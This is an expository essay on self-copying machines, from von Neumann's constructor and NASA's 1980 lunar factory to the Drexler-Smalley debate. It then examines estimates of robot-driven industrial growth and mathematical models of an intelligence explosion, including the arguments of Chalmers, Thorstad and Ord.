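Some people doubt that a machine could build a copy of itself, even in principle. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) collects the usual objections. One is that machines can only make things simpler than themselves, as an assembly line can make a car but no number of cars can make an assembly line. Another is that a machine needs a description of itself to build a copy. Because the description is part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of itself, and so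 on forever.

Von Neumann answered both objections in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949. He imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts, such as rigid bars, switches and artificial muscles. It carries a tape and has three working units, which *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such machines, calls the building, copying and control units:

- The constructor reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from loose parts.
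- The copier duplicates a tape without acting on what is written there.
- The controller switches the other two on and off in the right order.

The tape describes these three units. To reproduce, the machine goes through three steps:

1. The controller starts the copier, which turns the one tape into three identical tapes.
2. The controller starts the constructor, which reads one tape and builds a new constructor, copier and controller, using up that tape as it goes.
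3. The controller attaches a second tape to the new machine, keeps the third and lets the new machine go.

With only two tapes, the parent would end up without one and could not repeat the process.

This design avoids the regress because the tape describes the three units but not itself. The copier can duplicate the tape without a description of it, just as a photocopier can duplicate its own manual without instructions for printing one. The constructor follows the tape as instructions, while the copier reproduces it as a string of marks. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, although von Neumann worked out his scheme before anyone knew DNA's structure. Other schemes need no stored description. Freitas and Zachary (1981) mention one in which each half of a machine can inspect and rebuild the other.

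The scheme also answers the objection that machines can only make things simpler than themselves. If the tape also describes an additional machine, the constructor builds that machine along with the copy, so the parent produces more than itself. A random change in the description of the additional machine passes to all later generations, but a change in the description of the three units usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce. Von Neumann suspected that machines below some level of complexity, perhaps millions of simple parts, can only make simpler machines, while those above it can make more complex ones. But he did not show that successive generations would get better.

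To make the argument rigorous, von Neumann followed Ulam's suggestion and replaced the loose parts with an endless grid of square cells. Each cell is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends only on its present state and those of its four neighbors. Von Neumann worked out how patterns of cells could compute and build other patterns. He left the manuscript unfinished, and his editor, Arthur Burks, showed how to complete the self-copying pattern.

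The result proves that self-copying involves no contradiction, but not that anyone can build such a machine out of metal, because von Neumann assumes a supply of parts and his first model ignores fuel and energy. He admitted that by taking the parts for granted he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half. How hard self-copying is depends heavily on which parts the machine receives. In an example from Freitas and Gilbreath, a robot copies itself by inserting a fuse into an otherwise complete robot.

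### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a team at a NASA study in Santa Clara, California, considered a factory on the Moon that would copy itself using lunar soil and sunlight. One of the team's two designs starts with a 100-tonne "seed", roughly the lunar cargo of four Apollo missions, which unfolds into a disk 120 meters across with eight subsystems.

| Subsystem | What it does | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
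|---|---|---|
| Transponders | Help robots find their position | 1 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into basalt slabs with focused sunlight | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig, haul and level soil | 4.4 |
| Chemical plant | Separates soil into usable elements | 15–76 |
| Fabrication plant | Casts and cuts parts, makes electronics | 0.1–20 |
| Assembly plant | Stores parts and assembles machines | 6–7 |
| Computers | Control the factory | 2.2 |
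| Solar canopy | Supplies electricity | 22 |

The robots would first put up a small solar array, then lay the floor and assemble the rest around a central computer. After this first year, the factory could enlarge itself, build copies or make products. The team estimated the factory would need about 1.7 megawatts of power, with a range of 0.5 to 11.5.

The team chose the study's one-year copying time as a starting assumption and then estimated the equipment needed to achieve it. Making 100 tonnes of parts a year would take between 63 and 146 tonnes of equipment. By those figures, a factory could make its own mass in roughly eight to eighteen months of working time, if every subsystem performed as planned. Freitas and Gilbreath called the numbers crude estimates and the design a proof of principle. The team's other design might need gigawatts of power, about a thousand times more than this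 one, so the requirements were far from settled.

If each factory builds only its own copies, ten working years produce 512 factories with a yearly output of about 51,000 tonnes. If all the factories work together on each new one, it starts contributing sooner, and ten working years produce about 12,400 factories making 1.2 million tonnes a year. After 18 working years, the cooperative method yields 3.7 billion tonnes a year, close to the team's figure for humanity's entire industrial output. But each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle during the lunar night, so this would take 36 calendar years. Space also limits growth, because newer factories on a flat surface surround older ones. Unless the older factories can send materials outward, only those at the edge can keep multiplying.

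The team proposed to reach such a factory in four stages:

1. A robot assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy does the same.
2. The robot also assembles useful products.
3. It receives only bars, sheets and ingots, so it must make its own parts, including the parts of the machines that make parts.
4. It receives only soil and ore.

The team expected the last two stages to be much harder than the first two.

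### Closure

Closure is the share of parts, materials, energy and information that a self-copying system supplies for itself. A factory could have full energy closure because it makes its own solar cells, yet lack information closure because people on Earth steer its robots. To supply all its own parts, a factory must be able to make every kind, make enough of each, and make them fast enough.

A gap is hard to close because the machine that fills it has parts of its own, which may require further machines. Whether this process ends depends on how many new kinds of part each existing kind adds. Suppose a design has 1,000 kinds of part, and making them requires machines with 500 new kinds, which require another 250, and so on. The total approaches 2,000. If every ten kinds add nine new ones, the total approaches 10,000. If they add ten or more, the total grows without limit. Earth's economy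 shows that some finite set of machines, with people to run it, can make all its own members, but nobody knows how small such a set can be.

Materials raise a similar problem. To find out how much soil a factory must process, the NASA team calculated, for each element,

extraction ratio = share of the element in the product / (share in the soil × share recovered)

How much soil the robots must dig depends on the scarcest element they need. Iron makes up 13.2 percent of the soil in the Moon's dark plains, and the team assumed that the chemical plant would recover 93 percent of it. Making a kilogram of a product that is half iron therefore takes about 4 kilograms of soil. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million, so a kilogram of a product that is just 1 percent copper takes about 750 kilograms of soil.

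The team compared three recipes for a factory. One with only 18 elements reached full materials closure at a ratio of 45, or 4,500 tonnes of soil for a 100-tonne copy. Another, with the 84 elements that American industry used, needed a ratio of 2,984, or almost 300,000 tonnes. Every recipe passed 90 percent closure at a ratio between 2 and 14. Because the last 10 percent takes far more soil than the rest, designers can either do without rare elements or import a few percent of the mass. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had found that 90 to 96 percent closure was attainable. They called the imported remainder "vitamin parts", which were typically light items that are hard to make, such as chips, bearings and precision instruments.

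*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports that the lunar team nevertheless aimed for 100 percent closure of materials, parts and energy, though not necessarily of information. The design included a chip plant of about 7 tonnes. That figure looks optimistic, since chipmaking now depends on enormous plants and specialized suppliers in many countries. A system that imported its chips could still depend heavily on outside industry, even if the chips made up little of its mass.

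Imports also limit growth. A 100-tonne factory that must import 4 percent of its mass needs 4 tonnes of imports for each copy. If suppliers on Earth can deliver 1,000 tonnes a year, at most 250 new factories can start each year, however fast the robots work. The table begins with one factory and assumes that the number doubles every year until imports run short.

| Imported share of mass | New factories possible per year | Years of unhindered doubling | Factories after 20 years |
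|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 7 | 1,428 |
| 4% | 250 | 8 | 3,256 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 11,024 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 14 | 76,384 |
| None | No limit from imports | 20 | 1,048,576 |

Cutting imports from 4 percent to 0.1 percent adds only six more years of doubling. After that, the number of factories grows by a fixed amount each year. If the supply of imports grows by 3 percent a year, the number of factories eventually grows at that rate too. *Are self replicating machines feasible* therefore treats nearly complete closure of matter, energy and information as the most critical requirement. This is right for unlimited exponential growth, but a factory with 96 percent closure would still turn each imported tonne into 25 tonnes of factory, which might be worth having even without runaway growth.

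Later plans raise closure gradually. One that NASA researchers modeled in 2012 starts with simple, remotely controlled machines that cannot fully copy themselves, then adds local manufacturing over about 20 years. It requires landing as little as 12 tonnes of cargo on the Moon. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration*, an update of the 1980 concept, proposes a 10-tonne seed that grows to 100 tonnes before it makes its first copy.

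### Drexler, Smalley and the molecular assembler

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler proposed self-copying machines on the scale of molecules. His assembler would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bond where the designer wants. A programmed assembler could build many kinds of structure, including another assembler.

Copying is essential to this proposal because atoms are so small. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, and a single arm placing a million of them every second would need more than a trillion years. Finishing in a day would take about 600 trillion arms working at once. One assembler could grow to that number in 49 doublings. Drexler imagined an assembler that copies itself in 1,000 seconds, and at that rate the doublings would take less than 14 hours.

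Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that no such machine could exist. He said that putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers", and that real ones would be too fat and too sticky. A chemical reaction involves many neighboring atoms, and the fingers needed to control them all would not fit in the space. A finger might also be unable to release an atom it had picked up, because the atom would bond to it.

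Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter on the website of the Foresight Institute, an organization he had co-founded. He wrote that he had never proposed such fingers, and that an assembler would position whole reactive molecules, which would then react through ordinary chemistry. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells, already carry out precise chemistry without fingers for every atom. This is a good answer to the objection as Smalley had stated it, because ribosomes already build molecules according to instructions.

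In the exchange that Drexler and Smalley published in *Chemical & Engineering News* that December, Smalley argued instead that assemblers using something like enzymes would need water and would be limited to roughly the materials that living things make, which do not include steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his machines would work without water, using mechanical positioning to bring molecules together and keep them away from places where they might react wrongly. Smalley doubted that pushing molecules together gives enough control over how they react. The Foresight Nanotech Institute, the same organization under a later name, presented Smalley's acceptance of enzyme-like tools as a concession. He had conceded that point, but the dispute about dry, general-purpose assembly remained open. Biology proves that molecular machines can copy themselves, but not that they can do so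 with the range of materials Drexler wanted.

Researchers have been able to move single atoms with the tip of a scanning microscope since 1989, when a physicist at IBM began arranging 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials. This shows that placing atoms is possible, but not that it can be quick, general or cheap. The microscope cannot build a copy of itself, and a general-purpose assembler is still hypothetical.

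### Gray goo and factories that stay put

Drexler also described how assemblers might go wrong. Tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything might outcompete real ones and reduce the living world to dust within days. He called this gray goo and gave it only two paragraphs and a note. In the same book, he pointed out that exponential growth stops when raw materials run out. His replicator, which copied itself every 1,000 seconds, would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but only if its chemicals never ran out.

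Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought such fears to a wide audience in April 2000 with a *Wired* essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics are dangerous in a new way because their products can multiply, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. He wanted people to abandon some lines of research. Smalley worried that such talk would cost nanotechnology its public support. Robert Freitas, an editor of the NASA study, responded to Joy with the first quantitative analysis of gray goo. He found that fast-copying machines would give off a lot of waste heat, making them easier to detect.

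In 2004 Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that useful manufacturing does not need free-living replicators, because a machine that carries its own power plant, chemical plant and instructions is needlessly complicated and inefficient. A desktop factory could instead hold specialized machines in fixed places, move parts between them on conveyor belts, and depend on outside power and prepared chemicals. Such a factory could make the parts of a second factory, so output could grow exponentially even though nothing in the system could work outside it.

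The designers would deliberately keep the system below 100 percent closure, so that it could not copy itself without ingredients supplied from outside. This makes an accidental disaster much less likely, because someone would have to build a free-living replicator on purpose. It does not protect against people who want to build one as a weapon, and Drexler came to regard arms control as a far greater problem than gray goo. Britain's Royal Society concluded the same year that self-copying machines were too far off to concern regulators, but this did not settle whether they are feasible.

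### The industrial explosion

A robot economy on Earth would not need a compact seed like NASA's, because the existing economy already makes all its own machines. But it cannot yet do so without human labor. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, examines how fast production could grow once AI and robots supplied that labor. Davidson and Hadshar describe the note as rough and expect three stages.

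In the first stage, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through phone cameras and giving each person advice. Davidson and Hadshar estimated a twofold gain from better workers, a threefold gain from better-run firms and another doubling as office workers move into manual jobs, which multiply to a 12-fold gain that they rounded to about 10. The last doubling is doubtful worldwide, because manual workers far outnumber office workers, and without it the gain is sixfold. Either way, the gain happens only once. In the second stage, robots do all the physical work, including making more robots, so growth can lead to further growth. In the third, production shifts to very small machines, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones.

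The second stage depends on how long the number of robots takes to double. The note estimates this in two ways. Both assume today's machinery, plus cheap AI that can control a robot as well as people control their bodies.

The first calculation estimates how long physical capital takes to produce its own value. According to the note, American manufacturing produced $2.6 billion of value in 2022 with $5.4 billion of physical capital. Both figures must be meant in trillions, but the error does not affect the ratio. Dividing capital by yearly output gives 5.4 / 2.6, or about 2.1 years. (The note's summary table inverts this fraction and the one in the second calculation.) The note suggests that better management by AI might shorten the time by a factor of two to four, to between six months and a year.

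The second calculation estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and is twice as productive per hour, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthened this to between one and two years, because a growing robot population needs new factories, and building them quickly is expensive. They then shortened it to a year or less, because AI would replace the paid human thinking that goes into making a robot. In one supporting step, they mistakenly say that a robot does six times as much work in two years as in five months, when the correct figure is 4.8. Their conclusion still holds, because the higher cost of new factories affects only part of a robot's price.

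Both methods treat a price as if it were a physical rate, and neither covers the whole economy. The first leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that supply the factories. If these make up half of all the capital that has to double, and take four years to produce their own value, the starting figure rises from 2.1 to 2.7 years. The second uses the wages and robot prices of an economy with few humanoid robots, and rapid growth would change both. The note gives its result as "on the order of a year" in the main text but as a few years at the end of the appendix.

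Construction time matters a great deal. The next table starts from the manufacturing figures and assumes that all output goes into new capital, which never wears out but starts producing only when construction is finished. (If capital produces a fraction r of its own value each year and construction takes L years, the growth rate g satisfies g = re^(−gL).)

| Construction time | Doubling time at today's productivity | At twice that productivity | At four times |
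|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 years | 0.7 years | 0.4 years |
| 1 year | 2.0 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
| 2 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years | 1.2 years |

According to the note, a new factory now takes one to two years to build, so a doubling time of about a year would require large gains in productivity, faster construction, or both. These calculations seem to better support a doubling time of one to three years. That would still be very fast for an entire economy, although individual products such as solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

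### From years to days

Growth would speed up if robots became cheaper as people and machines made more of them. When the cost of a robot halves, the same effort produces twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data on how quickly robots get cheaper, so they borrowed figures from other fields. Costs halve after 1 to 2.5 doublings of production in hardware industries, 2 to 10 in energy industries and about 3 in the economy as a whole. Computer chips are an exception, at 0.2. They expected robot costs to halve after 1 to 5 doublings.

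If the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, then three months each, and so on. The total time never exceeds six years, however many doublings there are, so the formula must fail at some point, as with any hyperbolic curve. The note estimates that point from the number of robots the Earth could power. If robots could use 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches the planet, at 100 watts each, there could be 10^14 of them. That is a billion times the number of humanoid robots made so far, and the doubling time would by then be a few hours. Under the most optimistic learning curve it would be less than a second, which no physical factory could achieve.

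The note uses biology to judge what is physically possible. Some bacteria double within hours, but they may be too simple to direct. At 29°C, fruit flies become adults in seven days and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. A fruit fly population can therefore double in little more than a day. Rats take about six weeks. The note concludes that robot doublings could eventually take days or weeks.

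Engineers might design machines that copy themselves faster than animals do, because evolution did not select for the fastest possible factory. But fruit flies have poor closure. They eat sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made, and they contain no steel or silicon chips. Duckweed is a better example because it can double within days on sunlight, water and simple nutrients, though nobody knows how to make it build industrial equipment such as a power station.

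Energy limits growth in the nearer term. If a solar panel takes a year to generate the energy used to make it, an economy that runs on such panels cannot double every month. It could relax this limit at first by diverting power from other uses, and later panels may need much less energy to make, but both changes take time.

Mining is a similar case. Davidson and Hadshar think shortages of raw materials are unlikely to stop the process, because modern economies have always found substitutes or better ways to mine. But those economies took decades to double, and for most of history a shortage of land did hold growth down. Davidson and Hadshar concede that any one kind of capital that is slow to get cheaper could hold back everything else, like the imported 4 percent in the lunar example.

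Change could be radical even if doublings took much longer than days. Twenty doublings from 100,000 humanoid robots would produce about 100 billion, roughly a dozen for every person alive. This would take 40 years at a constant two years per doubling, or about six years if the first doubling took one year and costs halved after every three doublings. The note's upper limit of 10^14 robots would mean two for every three square meters of land, and people would probably want to stop well before that.

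## Mathematical models of accelerating growth

Good's intelligence explosion involves machines designing better machines, rather than robots building more robots from existing designs. For a long time, the argument for it was only a few sentences long and included no numbers. Philosophers have since spelled out its premises, and economists have written equations for it. In these equations, small differences in a few quantities determine whether progress runs away or slows down, and nobody has measured those quantities well.

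### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. People will create AI within centuries, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades, absent defeaters.
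3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades, absent defeaters.

It follows that AI++ will exist within a few centuries unless a defeater prevents it. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers thought that unwillingness, including a deliberate decision to prevent AI++, was the most likely of these. He did not count everything that might prevent AI++ as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be almost empty. For example, if machines turn out to be bad at designing better machines, that would not count as a defeater, and the argument would be wrong.

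To support the first premise, Chalmers pointed out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and that people may learn to emulate a brain. For the second, he argued that people will probably create AI by a method they can easily extend. A learning program, for example, usually improves with a better algorithm or more training. Some methods lack this property. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses, and a more exact emulation of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain itself.

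The third premise depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, 49 generations multiply intelligence by more than 100. But Chalmers also considered gains that halve each generation, from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, so that all the generations together add only about 21 percent. The AI researcher Toby Walsh made the same point in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016): a system could improve itself infinitely often without ever doubling its intelligence. If the gains shrink more slowly, from 10 percent to 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on, intelligence has no upper limit but takes about 620 generations to double and about six billion to grow tenfold.

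Someone who doubts that "intelligence" is a single measurable thing can restate the argument using one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second that people care about and that improves along with it. Chalmers admitted that the link between the two is an open question. For example, better programmers might do better science but be no better at making peace.

In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his earlier article. He wrote that his case might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. He also argued that even if machines could not become much cleverer than people, a machine that did in one second what the Manhattan Project did in years would still be far beyond us. This seems right, but it changes the argument, which then relies on the speed and number of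 machines rather than on their greater intelligence.

The reply also repeats a parody by a teacher in one of his audiences. A "superteacher" teaches better than anyone else and can therefore train even better teachers, which should lead to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, presumably because a teacher who is 10 percent better does not produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and because human brains have limits. Good's argument has the same form, so to be convincing it needs evidence that designing AI differs from teaching.

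### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad accepted for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputed how fast they would improve after that. He gave five reasons: extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, good ideas become harder to find, one bottleneck can hold up everything else, physical limits stop most growth, and intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it.

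Thorstad also found little support for the proportionality thesis in Chalmers's article. Chalmers had argued that a fairly small advantage in design ability allowed Alan Turing to invent the computer, while an average person invents nothing important. Thorstad replied that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. It is also doubtful that Turing was only slightly better at design than other people, or that his machines could design anything. These criticisms are convincing. AI has since begun to help design AI, by finding better training methods and writing code, but that alone does not show that the help grows in proportion to intelligence.

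Bostrom's model, from a 2014 book, sets the rate of improvement in AI equal to the effort that goes into improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so. If a system twice as intelligent supplies twice the effort and the difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. To get an explosion, Bostrom supposed that the difficulty falls as intelligence rises. Intelligence then grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. He based this assumption on the capacity of computers, which had doubled about every 18 months under what he took to be roughly constant effort. Thorstad objected that the effort was far from constant. According to research he cites, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as much work in 2014 as in 1971.

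The argument from physical limits is harder to assess. Chalmers accepted that such limits exist but thought it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to them. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) agree with Thorstad that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption and that obstacles usually make such growth level off in an S-shaped curve. But they say that nobody knows where growth will level off when AI automates AI research. Thorstad's objection is compatible with a limit of twice human ability or a million times human ability.

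Thorstad cited a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration as evidence that intelligence lags behind computing power. In each field, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that whether progress is linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Still, Thorstad can fairly ask believers in a singularity to name a scale on which progress is exponential and a higher score means greater ability to design AI.

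### The growth equation

The dispute becomes clearer when it has numbers. Let A stand for the capability of AI, or for the level of technology in general, and let it equal 1 today. Suppose that it grows according to

dA/dt = g A^(1+e)

Here dA/dt is the amount that A gains per year and g is the growth rate at the start. The growth rate at any later time is gA^e. It rises as A rises if e is positive, stays at g if e is zero, and falls if e is negative. Collecting A on one side and integrating from A = 1 at time zero gives

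(1 − A^(−e)) / e = g t, and therefore A = (1 − e g t)^(−1/e)

If e is positive, the expression in brackets shrinks to zero when t = 1/(e g), and A becomes infinite. With g = 0.02, or 2 percent a year, this happens after 100 years for e = 0.5 and after 500 years for e = 0.1. With e = 0, growth is exponential.

| | e = −0.5 | e = 0 | e = 0.1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A after 50 years | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4 |
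| A after 90 years | 3.6 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 100 |
| A after 100 years | 4 | 7.4 | 9.3 | infinite |
| A after 300 years | 16 | 403 | 9,537 | no value |
| A after 500 years | 36 | 22,026 | infinite | no value |
| Years until A reaches 1,000 | 3,062 | 345 | 249 | 97 |

With diminishing returns (e = −0.5), growth slows but does not stop. The yearly growth rate falls from 2 percent to 1 percent after a century and to a third of a percent after five centuries, when A is 36 times its starting value. This growth is enough for radical change in the long run, but the change does not escalate.

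### Harder ideas, more researchers

The value of e depends on two opposing effects. Ord starts from a growth theory that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers duplicate more of one another's work. The exponent β is positive and measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If L never changes, the exponent of A is below 1 and growth slows, as Thorstad expects.

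But if AI does the research, better AI also means more researchers. Suppose A measures how efficiently AI uses computers, so that doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Then L is proportional to A, the exponent of A becomes 1 + λ − β, and e = λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β.

So harder ideas do not by themselves mean slower progress. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, each doubling of A takes 41 percent more research than the last, but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes 29 percent less time. With β = 1.5, each doubling takes 183 percent more research and 41 percent more time than the last. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* proposes a test based on how many times output doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If output doubles exactly once, growth is exponential, and if it doubles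 more than once, progress accelerates.

In Thorstad's example of computer chips, the work needed per doubling rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips went through about 21 doublings in that time, so each doubling took only about 14 percent more work than the last. In a 1985 thought experiment by Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI research, AI takes over chip design and every doubling of chip speed doubles the speed of the designers. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and so on, for a total of four years. If each doubling also took 14 percent more work than the last, the total would still be less than five years.

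The trouble with Solomonoff's scenario is that faster chips also take more capital and time to manufacture, and their speed has physical limits, as Ord notes. He also points out that this kind of model describes an explosion in the number or speed of researchers who are no cleverer than before. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on raising its own intelligence.

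People disagree about how much a group of identical researchers would achieve. *Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025) defends the singularity hypothesis against recent critics. In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors imagined copying a talented researcher called Ava. A company that keeps hiring has to settle for less able people, but each new Ava would be as good as the first, so he expected research effort to grow in proportion to the number of copies. A critic answered that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all of Ava's blind spots, and that science advances through disagreement. The critic may be right about exact copies, but developers could train the copies differently.

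### When growth becomes a true singularity

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas in practice someone has to design and train each new system before it can help with the next. Ord calls the time needed to go once around this loop the generation time. He proved that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period (the sum of all the generation times is finite);
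- capability eventually passes every finite level (the sum of all the gains is infinite).

Suppose a system with capability A adds A² in each generation. In the continuous version, where dA/dt = A², a system that starts at 1 reaches infinity after one year. If each generation takes a year, however, its capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, and passes ten trillion in year six. This is far faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite on every date because only finitely many generations have passed.

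| Generation time | Gain per generation | True singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| Always one year | A² | No |
| Shrinks to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on | A multiplied by 2^A | No |
| Halves every time | 1 | Yes |
| Halves every time | Halves every time | No |

The third row produces a singularity from a modest, fixed gain because the generations become infinitely short, while the second does not, despite astronomical gains, because its generation times shrink too slowly. Some continuous equations, such as dA/dt = A log A, also grow faster than any exponential without reaching infinity. Ord reports that Kurzweil preferred this equation for that reason.

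Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some improvement loops take seconds, such as when a system rewrites the software that organizes its own work, but they improve only a small part of the system. Training a better model takes months, and developing a new way to print chips can take decades. If generation times reach a minimum while each generation improves AI by the same percentage, progress settles into fast exponential growth and later levels off at some ceiling.

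For example, suppose that each generation doubles capability, that the first takes a year, and that each later one takes 30 percent less time than the last. With no minimum time per generation, capability becomes infinite after 40 months. If every generation must take at least a month, capability has risen about a thousandfold after 40 months and doubles every month from then on. After five years it has risen a billionfold, compared with 32-fold if every generation had taken a year. The minimum rules out infinite capability but still allows radical change. Ord adds that AI could be dangerous even if it only made research ten times faster, because society would have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

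### When machines replace workers

Economists' models can produce explosive growth without machines being cleverer than people. In ordinary growth models, output depends on machines and workers, and adding machines alone brings diminishing returns because somebody has to operate them. In one common formula, output is K^(1/3) L^(2/3), where K is the stock of machines and L is the number of workers, so doubling only the machines raises output by 26 percent. If AI and robots can do every job, doubling the machines also doubles the workers, so output doubles too. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe fully automated production as a state in which machines can self-replicate.

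The growth rate of such an economy is sB − d, where s is the share of output it reinvests, B is the yearly output per dollar of machines, and d is the share of machines that wears out each year. In the table, d is assumed to be 5 percent.

| Yearly output per dollar of machines | Growth if 25% is reinvested | Growth if 50% is reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| $0.33 | 3% | 12% |
| $1 | 20% | 45% |
| $2 | 45% | 95% |

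Full automation therefore does not guarantee explosive growth. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* reports that many growth models yield growth of 20 percent a year or more once machines can do every task. In the simple model here, growth that fast requires machines that quickly produce output equal to their own value, much more investment, or both. The robot doubling times in the previous section are estimates of how quickly machines can produce that output.

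These rates are constant, but they rise if machines also do the research. Discoveries make machines more productive, and the extra output pays for more machines and more research. Adding this second loop to Jones's equation gives

dK/dt = sAK and dA/dt = δ K^λ A^(1−β)

If nothing else runs short and machines don't wear out, the solutions to these equations reach infinity at a finite date for any positive λ, even when β is larger than λ. Ideas get harder to find, but spending on researchers grows at an ever faster rate.

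*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines both feedback loops, the one between fields of research and the one through investment. Growth in the model becomes explosive if the two together are stronger than the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. Any model that reaches infinity must stop fitting reality before then, but growth could already be very fast by that point.

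William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a simpler calculation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the cognitive work that AI can do grows more than 500 times faster. If the figures were exactly 5 percent and 500 times, AI labor would multiply about 26-fold each year. If AI labor equaled 1 percent of human research labor today, it would be about six times human research labor in two years. They conclude that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

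Progress can grow more slowly than labor, however, because researchers duplicate one another's work. Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires research to go ten times faster on average. Without duplication (λ = 1), that takes ten times as much labor. With λ = 0.5 it takes 100 times as much, and with λ = 0.3 more than 2,000 times, even before ideas get harder to find. At the estimated growth rate, AI labor would pass all these figures within about four years, but the rate is uncertain. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective computing power, which includes gains from better algorithms, grows tenfold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect progress to be fast in mathematics and computer science and slower where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development.

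### Bottlenecks

Suppose making a product involves two equally important tasks, which a firm does at speeds a and b. If a worker must finish both, output is the harmonic mean of the two speeds, 2 / (1/a + 1/b). When both speeds are 1, output is 1. Making the first task ten times faster raises output to 1.82, and making it infinitely fast raises output only to 2, because the other task still takes as long as before.

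Thorstad credits a version of this argument to the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. The table gives the overall speed-up for different shares of the work.

| Share of work that AI does | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
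| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

Believers reply that full automation removes the slow task, as in the last row. This is correct if "full" includes everything the work depends on. In AI research, that could mean the computing power for experiments as well as the ideas for them. In medicine, it includes waiting to see whether patients recover. Automation of most tasks is weak evidence that a bottleneck has gone, because the difference between 99 and 100 percent matters far more than the difference between 50 and 51.

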